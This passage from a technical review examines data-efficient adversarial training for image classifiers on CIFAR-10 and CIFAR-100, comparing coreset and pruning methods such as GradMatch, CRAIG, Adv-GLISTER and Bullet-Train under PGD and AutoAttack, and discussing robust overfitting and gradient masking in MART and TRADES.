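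Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not meet the theorem's conditions and that nobody can find the exact maximum, so they use the example the attack produces. For plain adversarial training, they chose coresets with a one-step attack but trained with a ten-step attack. As with FGSM training, one step is adequate only while the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget.

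They tried two greedy algorithms, GradMatch and CRAIG, originally designed for ordinary training. The algorithms differ in how they would choose two images from a set of four with gradients (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, −1) and (0, 2), which add up to (6, 4).

GradMatch starts with the gradient that has the largest inner product with the total, which is (3, 1), and gives it a weight of 2.2. This leaves a remainder of (−0.6, 1.8). The gradient that best matches the remainder is (0, 2), so GradMatch adds it and recalculates both weights. The result is $2\cdot(3,1)+1\cdot(0,2)=(6,4)$, an exact match from half the images. (The real algorithm also penalises large weights slightly.)

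CRAIG tries to choose representative images that minimise the total distance from each image's gradient to the nearest chosen one. It weights each chosen image by the number of images it represents. Here it picks (2, 2), which represents three images, and (1, −1), which represents only itself. The weighted sum is (7, 5), an error of about 1.4. The total distance, about 3.4, is an upper limit on this error. CRAIG tries to minimise this limit, whereas GradMatch tries to minimise the error itself.

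Computing full gradients for 50,000 images would take too long, so both algorithms use only the gradients of the network's last layer and choose whole batches instead of single images. The batches contained 20 images for the ResNet-18 and 128 for a WideResNet-28-10 (a much larger network) trained with TRADES. The average gradient of 128 random images has a standard deviation about 11 times smaller than that of a single image's gradient, so these batches resemble one another, and choosing among them is closer to choosing at random than choosing among single images would be.

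Training begins with a warm start on all the data (36 epochs in the ResNet-18 experiment), and the algorithm then reselects the coreset every 20 epochs. In a shorter WideResNet experiment with CRAIG, reselecting every epoch instead of every ten raised robust accuracy from 48.90 to 50.06 per cent but reduced the speed-up over full training from 1.98 to 1.77. Frequent selection keeps the gradient match current and also lets the network train on more of the images over time, and either effect could explain the gain in accuracy.

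### What the convergence theorem covers

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a limit on how far coreset training can fall short of the lowest possible loss. Let $L(\theta)$ be the total adversarial loss on the training set, $\theta^*$ the weights that minimise it, and $\bar\Gamma$ the average gradient error over the $T$ steps of training. Then

$$\min_{t<T}L(\theta_t)-L(\theta^*)\le\Delta\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt T}+\bar\Gamma\right),$$

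where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $\sigma$ limits how fast the loss on an image changes with the weights, and $\Delta$ limits the distance between the weights and $\theta^*$. The first term in the brackets shrinks as training gets longer. The second is the average gradient error, and longer training doesn't remove it. A subset with a better gradient match gives a tighter guarantee, which is the reason for selecting by gradient matching.

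The theorem assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which is false for neural networks. It also assumes that the inner maximization is solved, while real training uses only the examples that its attack finds.

Even if these assumptions held, the bound would apply only to the loss on training images. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, note that large networks can reach almost zero adversarial training error and still perform disappointingly on test images. They also prove that, under certain conditions on the data, some networks with arbitrarily small adversarial training error generalise well. Since a low training loss can occur with good or poor generalisation, a bound on it can't replace an attack on test images.

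### Three results with half of CIFAR-10

Dolatabadi and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with PGD-50-10, using steps of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255. This is a demanding form of PGD, but training used the same kind of attack. They report no AutoAttack scores for these networks, so the test could have missed a weakness like GAIRAT's. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for plain adversarial training.

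| Network and schedule | All data | Half, CRAIG | Half, GradMatch | Minutes, all data | Minutes, CRAIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 120 epochs | 41.39 | 45.07 | 45.23 | 293 | 148 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 120 epochs | 45.49 | 41.78 | 42.16 | 2,713 | 1,365 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 60 epochs | 48.86 | 48.90 | 48.98 | 1,024 | 517 |

Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.6 points in every coreset run. Robust accuracy rose by almost four points on the small network, ResNet-18, fell by more than three on the large one, and stayed the same on the large one when training was half as long. Dolatabadi and colleagues explain in the first version of the paper that the ResNet-18 figures are averages over five runs, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

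Results with TRADES were mixed too. On the ResNet-18, both coresets lost about 2.7 points. On the WideResNet, CRAIG lost 1.3 points and GradMatch gained 2.8.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can reduce test robustness if it runs too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a large network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a ten-step attack, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, robust accuracy on the test images reached 56.8 per cent. By the end it had fallen to 48.6 per cent, although the network kept improving on attacked training images. Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1 to 86.6 per cent, so it did not reveal the decline in robustness.

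They named this decline robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, robust accuracy fell by 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet. Larger networks were more robust, but their robustness still declined during training. The decline shows up even when the network is tested with the attack used in training, unlike the collapse in single-step training.

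The simplest remedy is to keep an earlier checkpoint. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them throughout training and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. For a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1 per cent robust accuracy on the test set. The best checkpoint on the test set scored 53.3 per cent, but choosing it that way uses information from the test images. Other remedies, including weight penalties and two kinds of data augmentation, did no better on their own than early stopping.

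Checkpoint choice had already distorted at least one well-known comparison. Researchers took TRADES's reported robust accuracy of 56.6 per cent as a substantial improvement over plain adversarial training. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues got 57.7 per cent from plain adversarial training by using its best checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4 per cent.

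### How a long schedule can favour the subset

A data-efficient method can benefit from the same mistake. If it scored 52 per cent on the large network described above, it would beat the final full-data checkpoint by 3.4 points but trail the best one by 4.8.

Something similar probably happened in the ResNet-18 coreset comparison. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't offer this explanation or publish the training curves that could confirm it, so the evidence for it comes from their settings and other groups' results.

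The full-data baseline is suspiciously weak. It is a ResNet-18 trained for 120 epochs, but it scored about nine points less under PGD-50-10 than two networks of about the same size trained for a few dozen epochs. Those two, Wong and colleagues' PGD-7 network and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-10 network, scored 50.69 and 50.04 per cent at the same budget. Even the coreset networks scored about five points less than those two.

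Its learning rate also started at 0.01, a tenth of the value that Rice and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network began to overfit when the rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. On SVHN, where they started at 0.01, overfitting began before they first lowered the rate. A network that trains for 120 epochs at 0.01 or less therefore has plenty of time to overfit.

The coreset run also probably did less training than its nominal 120 epochs. Training for 36 epochs on all the data and another 84 on half of it is equivalent to 78 full epochs, or 65 per cent of full training, but the run took only 50.5 per cent of the time. According to the formulas in the published algorithm, selection starts at epoch 72. If the run skipped the epochs between 36 and 72, it did the equivalent of $36+48/2=60$ full epochs, which fits the measured time. It would then have made about half as many weight updates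 as the fully trained network it beat. Training on all the data for 60 epochs would have been a useful comparison, but the paper reports it only for the WideResNet.

There, halving the schedule raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points with all the data and by 7.1 points with CRAIG's half. This is consistent with robust overfitting, in which longer training lowers robust accuracy. The larger drop from longer training on the coreset also makes sense, because the network sees each selected image as often per epoch as in full training but has fewer images to memorise. This doesn't explain why ResNet-18 did better with the coreset than with the full data at 120 epochs. A small network may memorise less, but testing that would require a shorter ResNet-18 run.

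The WideResNet results favour the shorter schedule over the smaller dataset when computing time is fixed. Training on all the data for 60 epochs took 1,024 minutes and gave 48.86 per cent. Training on half the data with the 120-epoch schedule took 1,365 minutes and gave 41.78 per cent with CRAIG.

Training with both halved took 517 minutes and lost no measured robustness, which is the best evidence here for coresets. However, 60 epochs may still be too long for the full-data network, since smaller networks with short schedules scored above 50 per cent. A fairer comparison would use held-out images to select each network's best checkpoint and report the robustness each method reaches in the same computing time.

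### Whether leaving images out helps by itself

A subset could also beat the full dataset because training on some images reduces robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* tests this by removing images from CIFAR-10. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80 to 53.36 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19 to 84.70. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) also reports that training on a subset of MNIST chosen by loss improved robustness.

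The proposed reason is memorisation. A network trained with the 5,000 hardest images classified almost all of them correctly under attack, while one trained without them got almost none right. In ordinary-length runs, test robustness began to fall just as robust accuracy on the hard training images began to rise.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that removing images with small loss under attack eliminated robust overfitting, while removing those with large loss did not.

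The two findings may be compatible because an image's loss changes during training. Yu and colleagues traced most of the overfitting to images whose loss became small only after the learning rate was cut. These could be hard images that the network had just memorised, but neither experiment tests this directly.

It isn't clear that either mechanism applies to coresets. Images with large adversarial gradients contribute most to the sum that the selection tries to match, so gradient matching may well keep hard images. The coreset also changes during training, and the warm start includes every image. Testing this would require checking which images the coresets contained and whether removing those images from a full-data run, stopped at a good point, made it more robust.

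### Seen and unseen attacks

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried coresets with perceptual adversarial training. This method limits the attacker by a learned measure of how different two images look, rather than by the change to each pixel. They trained ResNet-50 networks and tested them with two perceptual attacks like the one used in training ("seen") and several attacks that the networks had not trained on ("unseen"). The unseen attacks included AutoAttack with $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets, StAdv, which warps the image slightly, and ReColor, which shifts its colours.

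On CIFAR-10, using 40 per cent of the data with CRAIG reduced average accuracy from 48.04 to 46.55 per cent on unseen attacks and from 15.32 to 13.49 on seen ones. Training took 767 minutes instead of 1,683. The individual scores on unseen attacks differ more than the average:

| Unseen attack on CIFAR-10 | All data | CRAIG, 40% | GradMatch, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ | 43.27 | 39.98 | 39.20 |
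| AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$, budget 8/255 | 37.96 | 33.94 | 34.11 |
| StAdv | 48.68 | 49.60 | 48.86 |
| ReColor | 62.23 | 62.69 | 62.26 |

Both coresets lost three to four points under the two versions of AutoAttack and gained slightly under the other attacks. These AutoAttack runs used 20 iterations instead of the usual 100, so the true robust accuracies may be lower. The drop is still clearer in these runs than in the averages. But the networks were trained with an unusual objective, so the same drop might not occur with plain adversarial training.

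The average is even more misleading on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. Training on half the data, chosen by CRAIG, lowered average accuracy on unseen attacks by only 0.18 points, from 53.23 to 53.05 per cent. But accuracy under StAdv rose from 19.29 to 37.47 per cent, which offset losses averaging about five points on the other four attacks. Accuracy fell from 57.37 to 51.54 per cent under AutoAttack with the $\ell_2$ budget, from 76.25 to 71.79 per cent under an attack based on JPEG compression, and by more than six points under AutoAttack with the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

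The improvement against StAdv is real and may be useful. But an average that lets it offset a loss of $\ell_\infty$ robustness would mislead someone who cares about that loss.

### Adding the unselected images without attacking them

Training on a coreset discards the unselected images, but they can instead be used for training unattacked. Dolatabadi and colleagues tried this with the ResNet-18, minimising the average of the adversarial loss on the coreset and the ordinary loss on the remaining half of CIFAR-10.

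| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAIG coreset only | 80.36 | 45.07 | 148 |
| CRAIG coreset, other half clean | 84.43 | 39.83 | 152 |
| GradMatch coreset only | 80.67 | 45.23 | 148 |
| GradMatch coreset, other half clean | 84.31 | 40.05 | 153 |
| All data attacked | 83.14 | 41.39 | 293 |

Adding the clean images raised clean accuracy by about four points and lowered robust accuracy by about five. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute this to the known trade-off between the two. Training on clean images encourages the network to use any feature that helps classification, including features that an attacker can easily change. Averaging the adversarial loss with another loss also reduces its weight in the training objective, so increasing that weight might recover some robustness.

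The mixed CRAIG network had 1.3 points more clean accuracy and 1.6 points less robust accuracy than the full-data network, and it trained in about half the time. The full-data network had probably overfitted, so this comparison probably understates how much robustness the mixed network lost by training on clean images. Adding those images lowered robust accuracy by 5.2 points compared with the coreset-only network, which was trained with the same share of the data attacked. Methods that attack only part of each batch also train on the rest clean, so they may lose a similar amount of robustness.

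## Pruned training sets scored by both PGD and AutoAttack

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested their plain CIFAR-10 coreset networks with PGD alone. Li and colleagues used similar selection rules and tested the networks in their main comparison with both PGD and AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, none of the pruned networks in that comparison matched the network trained on the full dataset, and most trailed it by more than they did under PGD, although Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that robust accuracy is "similar or superior" to that of unpruned training.

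### Two pruning rules and Bullet-Train

Both pruning rules train on a fixed share of the images and choose a new subset every 20 epochs. Adv-GRAD-MATCH applies the gradient matching described above to attacked images. Adv-GLISTER instead picks the subset $S$ that should give the best network on held-out images. It minimises

$$G(S)=\sum_{(x,y)\in V}L(\theta_S,x+\delta^*,y),$$

where $V$ is a validation set, $\theta_S$ the weights after training on $S$, and $\delta^*$ the perturbation that an attack finds. Adv-GLISTER needs 10 per cent of the training data for this validation set.

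Training a network on every candidate subset would take too long, but a first-order estimate shows which images the rule favours. One training step of size $\eta$ on an image with gradient $g$ changes the validation loss by about $-\eta\,g\cdot g_V$, where $g_V$ is the gradient of the validation loss. If $g_V=(1,2)$, the four gradients from the coreset example, (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, −1) and (0, 2), have inner products with $g_V$ of 5, 6, −1 and 4. The rule therefore selects (2, 2) and (3, 1), whereas GradMatch selected (3, 1) and (0, 2). An image ranks high if training on it helps against the attack used for selection, which may be weaker than the one used for evaluation.

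*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps every image and divides each batch into three groups. Outliers, which the network gets wrong even without an attack, get no attack steps. Boundary images, which it gets right until an attack changes them, get ten. Robust images, which it still gets right under attack, get at most two.

Identifying the boundary images exactly would require running the attack that the method is meant to avoid. Hua and colleagues therefore use the variance of the network's output probabilities, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. With ten classes, an image with all its probability on the right class has a variance of 0.09, and one split evenly between two classes has 0.04. The method treats the images with the highest values as robust. It sets their number according to the robust accuracy on recent batches, reduced by a fifth as a precaution.

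With TRADES on CIFAR-10, 28 per cent of images were in the boundary group, 54 per cent were in the robust group and 18 per cent were outliers. The average image therefore gets $0.28\times10+0.54\times2\approx3.9$ attack steps instead of ten. Including the weight update, that makes 4.9 forward-backward passes per image instead of 11. The theoretical speed-up is about 2.3, and the measured speed-up was 2.2.

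The evidence for favouring boundary images comes from handwritten digits, where full training reached 90.6 per cent robust accuracy. Accuracy stayed below 40 per cent when the boundary images were left unattacked, but fell only to 89.2 per cent when the robust images were. Hua and colleagues sorted the images here with a real ten-step attack, so the experiment doesn't test the variance rule. On CIFAR-10, the robust images mattered more than they had on the digits. TRADES scored 52.10 per cent under PGD-20 when training used no attack steps on them, and 56.35 per cent when it used two steps on each.

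### The scores under both attacks

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs with TRADES and with MART. The pruned training sets kept 30 per cent of CIFAR-10 or 50 per cent of CIFAR-100. In the tables, PGD refers to PGD-50-10 with a step size of 2/255, and the perturbation budget is 8/255. The two "change" columns give the difference, in percentage points, from training on the full dataset with the same objective. The speed-up is per epoch.

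**CIFAR-10, pruned to 30 per cent**

| Objective | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Change, PGD | Change, AutoAttack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Full | 82.73 | 51.83 | 49.06 | – | – | – |
| TRADES | Bullet-Train | 84.60 | 50.82 | 47.93 | −1.01 | −1.13 | 2.16 |
| TRADES | Adv-GLISTER | 77.62 | 46.06 | 41.61 | −5.77 | −7.45 | 3.45 |
| TRADES | Adv-GRAD-MATCH | 75.67 | 45.96 | 42.19 | −5.87 | −6.87 | 3.01 |
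| MART | Full | 80.96 | 52.59 | 46.94 | – | – | – |
| MART | Bullet-Train | 85.29 | 50.64 | 43.77 | −1.95 | −3.17 | 1.65 |
| MART | Adv-GLISTER | 71.97 | 46.25 | 39.86 | −6.34 | −7.08 | 3.44 |
| MART | Adv-GRAD-MATCH | 73.67 | 47.07 | 40.98 | −5.52 | −5.96 | 3.09 |

**CIFAR-100, pruned to 50 per cent**

| Objective | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Change, PGD | Change, AutoAttack | Speed-up |
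|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Full | 55.85 | 27.35 | 23.39 | – | – | – |
| TRADES | Bullet-Train | 59.43 | 28.08 | 23.85 | +0.73 | +0.46 | 2.23 |
| TRADES | Adv-GLISTER | 51.26 | 24.78 | 20.57 | −2.57 | −2.82 | 1.91 |
| TRADES | Adv-GRAD-MATCH | 51.03 | 24.60 | 20.42 | −2.75 | −2.97 | 1.88 |
| MART | Full | 54.85 | 25.08 | 22.66 | – | – | – |
| MART | Bullet-Train | 57.44 | 24.14 | 21.55 | −0.94 | −1.11 | 1.64 |
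| MART | Adv-GLISTER | 46.36 | 24.01 | 19.79 | −1.07 | −2.87 | 2.02 |
| MART | Adv-GRAD-MATCH | 48.07 | 26.11 | 21.24 | +1.03 | −1.42 | 2.00 |

With TRADES on CIFAR-10, Adv-GLISTER loses 5.77 points under PGD and 7.45 under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have understated the loss by 1.68 points, more than a fifth of the AutoAttack figure. All eight pruned networks in the tables lose more under AutoAttack than under PGD, by 0.2 to 2.5 points and by 1.1 on average. The eight results are not independent, because each fully trained network is the baseline for two pruned ones.

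On CIFAR-10, PGD already showed most of the robustness lost to pruning. Pruning lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 6.3 points under PGD and by 5 to 9 points on clean images, which was enough to cast doubt on the word "similar" even without AutoAttack. For TRADES on CIFAR-100, the losses measured under the two attacks differed by at most 0.25 points.

The PGD scores give "superior" a little support. Li and colleagues also ran PGD at budgets of 4/255 and 16/255, which makes 24 PGD scores for the eight pruned networks. Three of the 24 beat full training, all with MART on CIFAR-100. None of the clean or AutoAttack scores do. In the body of the paper, Li and colleagues acknowledge that both clean and robust accuracy decrease on CIFAR-10. At 16/255, the pruned TRADES networks scored 16.52 and 17.49 per cent, below the 19.43 per cent of full TRADES. Li and colleagues stress the improvement over 16.05 per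 cent, which is Bullet-Train's score. *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (2024) describes Adv-GLISTER as a method that speeds up training "but considerably reduces the performance of the model".

Pruning does speed up training, but it isn't always the best way to do so. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, Bullet-Train is faster than either pruning rule, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is more than three points higher. Bullet-Train can also run on a pruned dataset. Combining it with Adv-GLISTER gives the largest speed-up, 5.66 times for TRADES on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under AutoAttack is 40.77 per cent, only 0.84 points below Adv-GLISTER alone. With MART on CIFAR-100, however, adding Bullet-Train to Adv-GRAD-MATCH lowered robust accuracy by another 2.6 points.

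The TRADES comparison may be less fair than it looks. Li and colleagues report a "robustness regularization factor" of 1 in an experiment on training length, and the Adv-GLISTER figures there are identical to those in the main comparison, which suggests that both used the same setting. If this factor is the $\beta$ of TRADES and the full network used the customary 6, the pruned networks were trained with much less emphasis on robustness. However, a lower $\beta$ should have raised their clean accuracy, which fell along with their robust accuracy.

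### When the second attack changes the winner

With MART on CIFAR-100, Adv-GRAD-MATCH uses half the data and scores 26.11 per cent under PGD, compared with 25.08 for full training. The pruned network looks more robust under PGD, but the ranking reverses under AutoAttack, where it scores 21.24 per cent and the full network 22.66. Sampling error could explain either difference, though it less easily explains the 2.45-point swing between the two attacks.

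The pruned network's advantage under PGD also grows with the perturbation budget. The network is 6.8 points behind on clean images and 3.1 behind at 4/255, but 1.0 ahead at 8/255 and 2.2 ahead at 16/255. Part of this trend may be real, since a network can lose accuracy on easy inputs and gain it on hard ones. But the lead at 8/255 disappeared under AutoAttack, and Li and colleagues report no AutoAttack scores at 16/255.

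Bullet-Train with TRADES on CIFAR-100 beats full training by 0.73 points under PGD and 0.46 under AutoAttack. These differences are small enough that they could be sampling error. Still, matching full training in less than half the time would be a good result, and clean accuracy rose by 3.6 points.

Bullet-Train's lead over full TRADES depends on the budget. It is 1.9 points ahead at 4/255 but 1.3 points behind at 16/255. In all four settings, it raises clean accuracy and does worse than full training at 16/255. This looks like a shift towards clean accuracy, which full TRADES with a smaller $\beta$ might also achieve. Comparing Bullet-Train with that version of TRADES would show how much of the lead comes from choosing the right images.

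Hua and colleagues' own tests were less demanding. The only attack they report for MART is PGD-20, under which Bullet-Train raised robust accuracy from 57.39 to 58.74 per cent on a larger network. Li and colleagues found a loss with MART on CIFAR-10, of 1.95 points under PGD and 3.17 under AutoAttack, but because the networks differ, this doesn't prove that the original gain wasn't real. For TRADES, Hua and colleagues also used a stronger version of PGD, with 100 steps and ten restarts, and the scores with and without Bullet-Train differed by 0.01 points.

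MART and TRADES also change places between attacks when the networks are trained on all of CIFAR-10. MART leads by 0.8 points under PGD and trails by 2.1 under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues found the same reversal on their ResNet-18 networks. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports it for larger networks, where MART leads by 55.84 per cent to 54.98 under PGD and trails by 50.94 to 52.54 under AutoAttack. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) reports MART ahead under PGD-20 and behind under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The clean accuracies in these last two papers are identical, so they probably tested the same pair of published networks and count as one piece of evidence.

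### Why the gap between attacks differs by objective

On full CIFAR-10, accuracy is 2.77 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD for TRADES, and 5.65 points lower for MART. A drop of two or three points is ordinary. Croce and Hein report that a published TRADES network scored 55.28 per cent under APGD with cross-entropy, 53.10 under APGD with the targeted difference of logits ratio, and 53.08 under all four AutoAttack attacks together. Nearly all of that 2.20-point difference came from changing the loss and targeting particular classes, but MART's larger drop needs another explanation.

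MART trains on attacked images and adds a penalty that depends on how well the network classifies the clean image. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) writes the loss as

$$L_{\text{BCE}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+\gamma\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big),$$

with $\gamma=6$. Here $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the true class on the clean image. The first term, boosted cross-entropy, is ordinary cross-entropy plus $-\log(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k)$, which penalises the most probable wrong class. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ gives an image with $p_y=0.3$ seven times the weight of one with $p_y=0.9$.

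*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports that MART tends to cause moderate gradient masking against weak attacks such as PGD-20. In the most extreme case, the robust accuracy of a very large network trained with extra data fell from 71.08 to 60.63 per cent under a stronger set of attacks. The paper doesn't identify which part of MART is responsible, so the causes suggested below are conjectures.

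MART's networks may adapt to cross-entropy, because its training attack maximises cross-entropy while that of TRADES maximises the KL divergence. Networks can adapt to the loss used in the training attack. When Gowal and colleagues used the margin loss there, accuracy was 5.9 points lower under their stronger attacks than under margin-loss PGD, compared with 3.1 points lower after training with cross-entropy. But the choice of training attack can't be the whole cause, because plain adversarial training also uses cross-entropy, and in the figures of Sriramanan and colleagues it lost less accuracy than TRADES between PGD-500 and AutoAttack.

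The weight $1-p_y(x)$ is a more likely cause. Fakorede and colleagues also weighted images by the network's confidence on the clean version, and their network gained accuracy under PGD but lost it under AutoAttack. MART's weighting is milder because it affects only the second term of the loss, and every image still contributes to the first. Training MART with the weight held constant would test this explanation.

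Ma and colleagues offer a third candidate, imbalanced gradients. An attack on the margin loss follows the sum of two gradients, one for raising the highest wrong logit and one for lowering the true logit. If these point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one. In their one-dimensional example with a budget of 2, the gradient for lowering the true logit is larger and moves the input to +2, where the classifier is still correct, although it would have misclassified the input at −2.

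The attack by Ma and colleagues spends its first 20 steps on one of the margin's two terms and the remaining 80 on the whole margin. It reduced MART's accuracy from 55.84 per cent under PGD to 51.50, and TRADES's from 54.98 to 52.74, so MART fell below TRADES even without AutoAttack. MART also has a high imbalance ratio, their measure of how far one term dominates. However, they count a defence as susceptible only if their attack beats the best earlier single attack by more than two points. The difference on MART was 1.4 points, and MART is not one of the six defences they list.

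None of these ideas explains the CIFAR-100 results. With full training, the drop from PGD to AutoAttack is smaller for MART (2.42 points) than for TRADES (3.96). After pruning with Adv-GRAD-MATCH, MART's drop doubles to 4.87, while TRADES's hardly changes. The drop evidently depends on the dataset and the training images as well as the objective, or it varies a good deal between runs. Li and colleagues report only the combined AutoAttack score, so readers can't tell whether the new loss, the targeting or Square Attack made the difference.

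TRADES can also cause gradient masking. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained networks with it on CIFAR-100 at $\beta=3$, changing only the random seed. Seven of ten runs showed signs of masking. Accuracy in such runs averaged 14.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, compared with 4.3 points lower in regular runs. Smaller values of $\beta$, smaller batches and higher learning rates made masking more common. The gap for the pruned TRADES networks on CIFAR-100 is 4.2 points, so they look like regular runs.

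### Subset size and training length

Li and colleagues also varied the subset size from 10 to 70 per cent of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose gradually towards that of full training, and they chose 30 per cent as a compromise between robustness and speed. They ran only PGD in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the extra loss under AutoAttack shrinks as the subset grows. Robustness with a 70 per cent subset might reasonably be called "similar", but by the estimate in the background section, training would be only about 1.3 times as fast as on the full dataset.

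Choosing new subsets more often improved robustness, especially for Adv-GLISTER. In 200-epoch TRADES runs, going from four selections to nine raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 40.44 to 42.43 per cent but lowered its speed-up from 3.15 to 2.93. Adv-GRAD-MATCH gained 0.6 points.

Training for longer narrowed the gap to full training, but for two different reasons:

| TRADES on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 100 epochs | PGD, 200 epochs | AutoAttack, 100 epochs | AutoAttack, 200 epochs |
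|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 51.83 | 49.64 | 49.06 | 47.53 |
| Adv-GLISTER, 30% | 46.06 | 46.11 | 41.61 | 42.43 |
| Adv-GRAD-MATCH, 30% | 45.96 | 46.49 | 42.19 | 43.63 |

Under AutoAttack, Adv-GRAD-MATCH trailed training on the full dataset by 6.9 points after 100 epochs and by 3.9 after 200. About half of this change came from the network trained on pruned data getting better, and half from the full-data network getting worse, presumably through robust overfitting. The full-data network was therefore better at 100 epochs, and the pruned-data network was still 5.4 points behind that result after 200.

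At the measured speed-ups, 100 epochs of Adv-GRAD-MATCH take as long as 33 epochs on all the data, and 200 epochs take as long as 73. Li and colleagues didn't train TRADES on all the data for 33 or 73 epochs, so their results don't show whether pruning is better than stopping sooner. The short full-data runs of Wong and colleagues and of Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest it isn't, since they reached 50 to 51 per cent under PGD-50-10, while no pruned TRADES network here exceeds 46.5. Those runs used plain adversarial training and a different learning-rate schedule, so the comparison is indirect.

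## Attacking only part of each batch: claims of 2025 and 2026

Bullet-Train uses fewer attack steps on images it treats as safe. A simpler way to save computation is to attack a fixed share of each batch and leave the other images clean. Ye and colleagues report that attacking a quarter of each batch gave a CIFAR-10 network 40.25 per cent robust accuracy, against 38.02 per cent for full adversarial training. When Asante and colleagues reran the method ten months later, it scored about 32 per cent, more than four points below full training. They propose a different selection rule, which beat full training in their tests. Neither paper reports a score under AutoAttack, and in both papers the fully trained network is much less robust than similar networks elsewhere.

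### Selecting by loss

Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, keep the examples with the highest loss. Their method attacks every image in the batch with 20 steps of PGD, pools the clean and attacked versions, and updates the weights using only a share $P$ of the pool:

$$S=\operatorname{top}_P\big\{L(\theta,\tilde x,y_i):\ \tilde x\in\{x_i,\ x_i+\delta_i\}\big\}.$$

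Here $\operatorname{top}_P$ keeps the fraction $P$ of examples with the largest loss. An example with a loss near zero barely changes the weights, so leaving it out should do little harm.

It also saves little computation, because the method computes every attack before it selects anything. For each clean image, 20 attack steps take 20 forward and 20 backward passes. Training on both versions of the image adds two of each, for 44 passes in total. Keeping half the pool removes one backward pass, or 2.3 per cent of the total. The measured training time fell from 20,200 to 19,771 seconds, or 2.1 per cent.

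Mendonça and colleagues report that with $P=0.5$, their method at first selected more attacked examples than clean ones, but the number of clean examples rose after a few epochs. They suggest that the network learns the adversarial problem first and then improves its clean accuracy. However, a working attack raises the loss, so whenever a clean image is in the top half by loss, its attacked version should be there too. Clean examples could outnumber attacked ones only if the attack had lowered the loss on some images, which would be a sign that the training attack was failing. Counting those images would have shown whether this happened.

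Mendonça and colleagues evaluated their networks with 20-step PGD and did not use AutoAttack because it takes more computation. They mainly claim a better balance between clean and robust accuracy, with robust accuracy close to that of training on the whole pool.

### Selecting by margin or by gradient

Ye and colleagues select images before attacking them, so they avoid most of the attacks. Their margin rule gives each image a weight that depends on its logit margin $m(x)$:

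$$w(x)=\frac{1}{|m(x)|+\epsilon_0},$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing each weight by the batch total gives the probabilities for a random draw. Suppose four images have margins of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and −4. Their weights are about 10, 2, 0.5 and 0.25, so a single draw picks them with probabilities of 78, 16, 4 and 2 per cent. Because the formula uses the absolute value, an image that the network gets badly wrong has as little chance as one that it gets confidently right.

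The gradient-matching rule compares the gradient $g(x)$ of an image's clean loss with the average gradient $\bar g$ of the batch:

$$w(x)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g(x)\cdot\bar g}{\|g(x)\|\,\|\bar g\|}\right).$$

For the four gradients in the coreset example, (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, −1) and (0, 2), the probabilities are 36, 36, 7 and 21 per cent. Unlike coreset selection, the rule scores each image separately, so it tends to pick similar images, while GradMatch looks for a combination whose gradients add up to the total. The rule also differs in using gradients on clean images, which do not directly measure how easily an attack would succeed.

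For the first two epochs the method selects at random, since an untrained network's margins mean little. After that, it minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}L(\theta,x_i,y_i),$$

where $S$ is the selected subset and $B$ is the batch size. With a quarter of the batch selected and $\lambda=1$, the attacked version of a selected image counts four times as much as a clean image, and the two terms have equal weight overall. The balance affects how much robustness the network gains, but the paper gives no value for $\lambda$.

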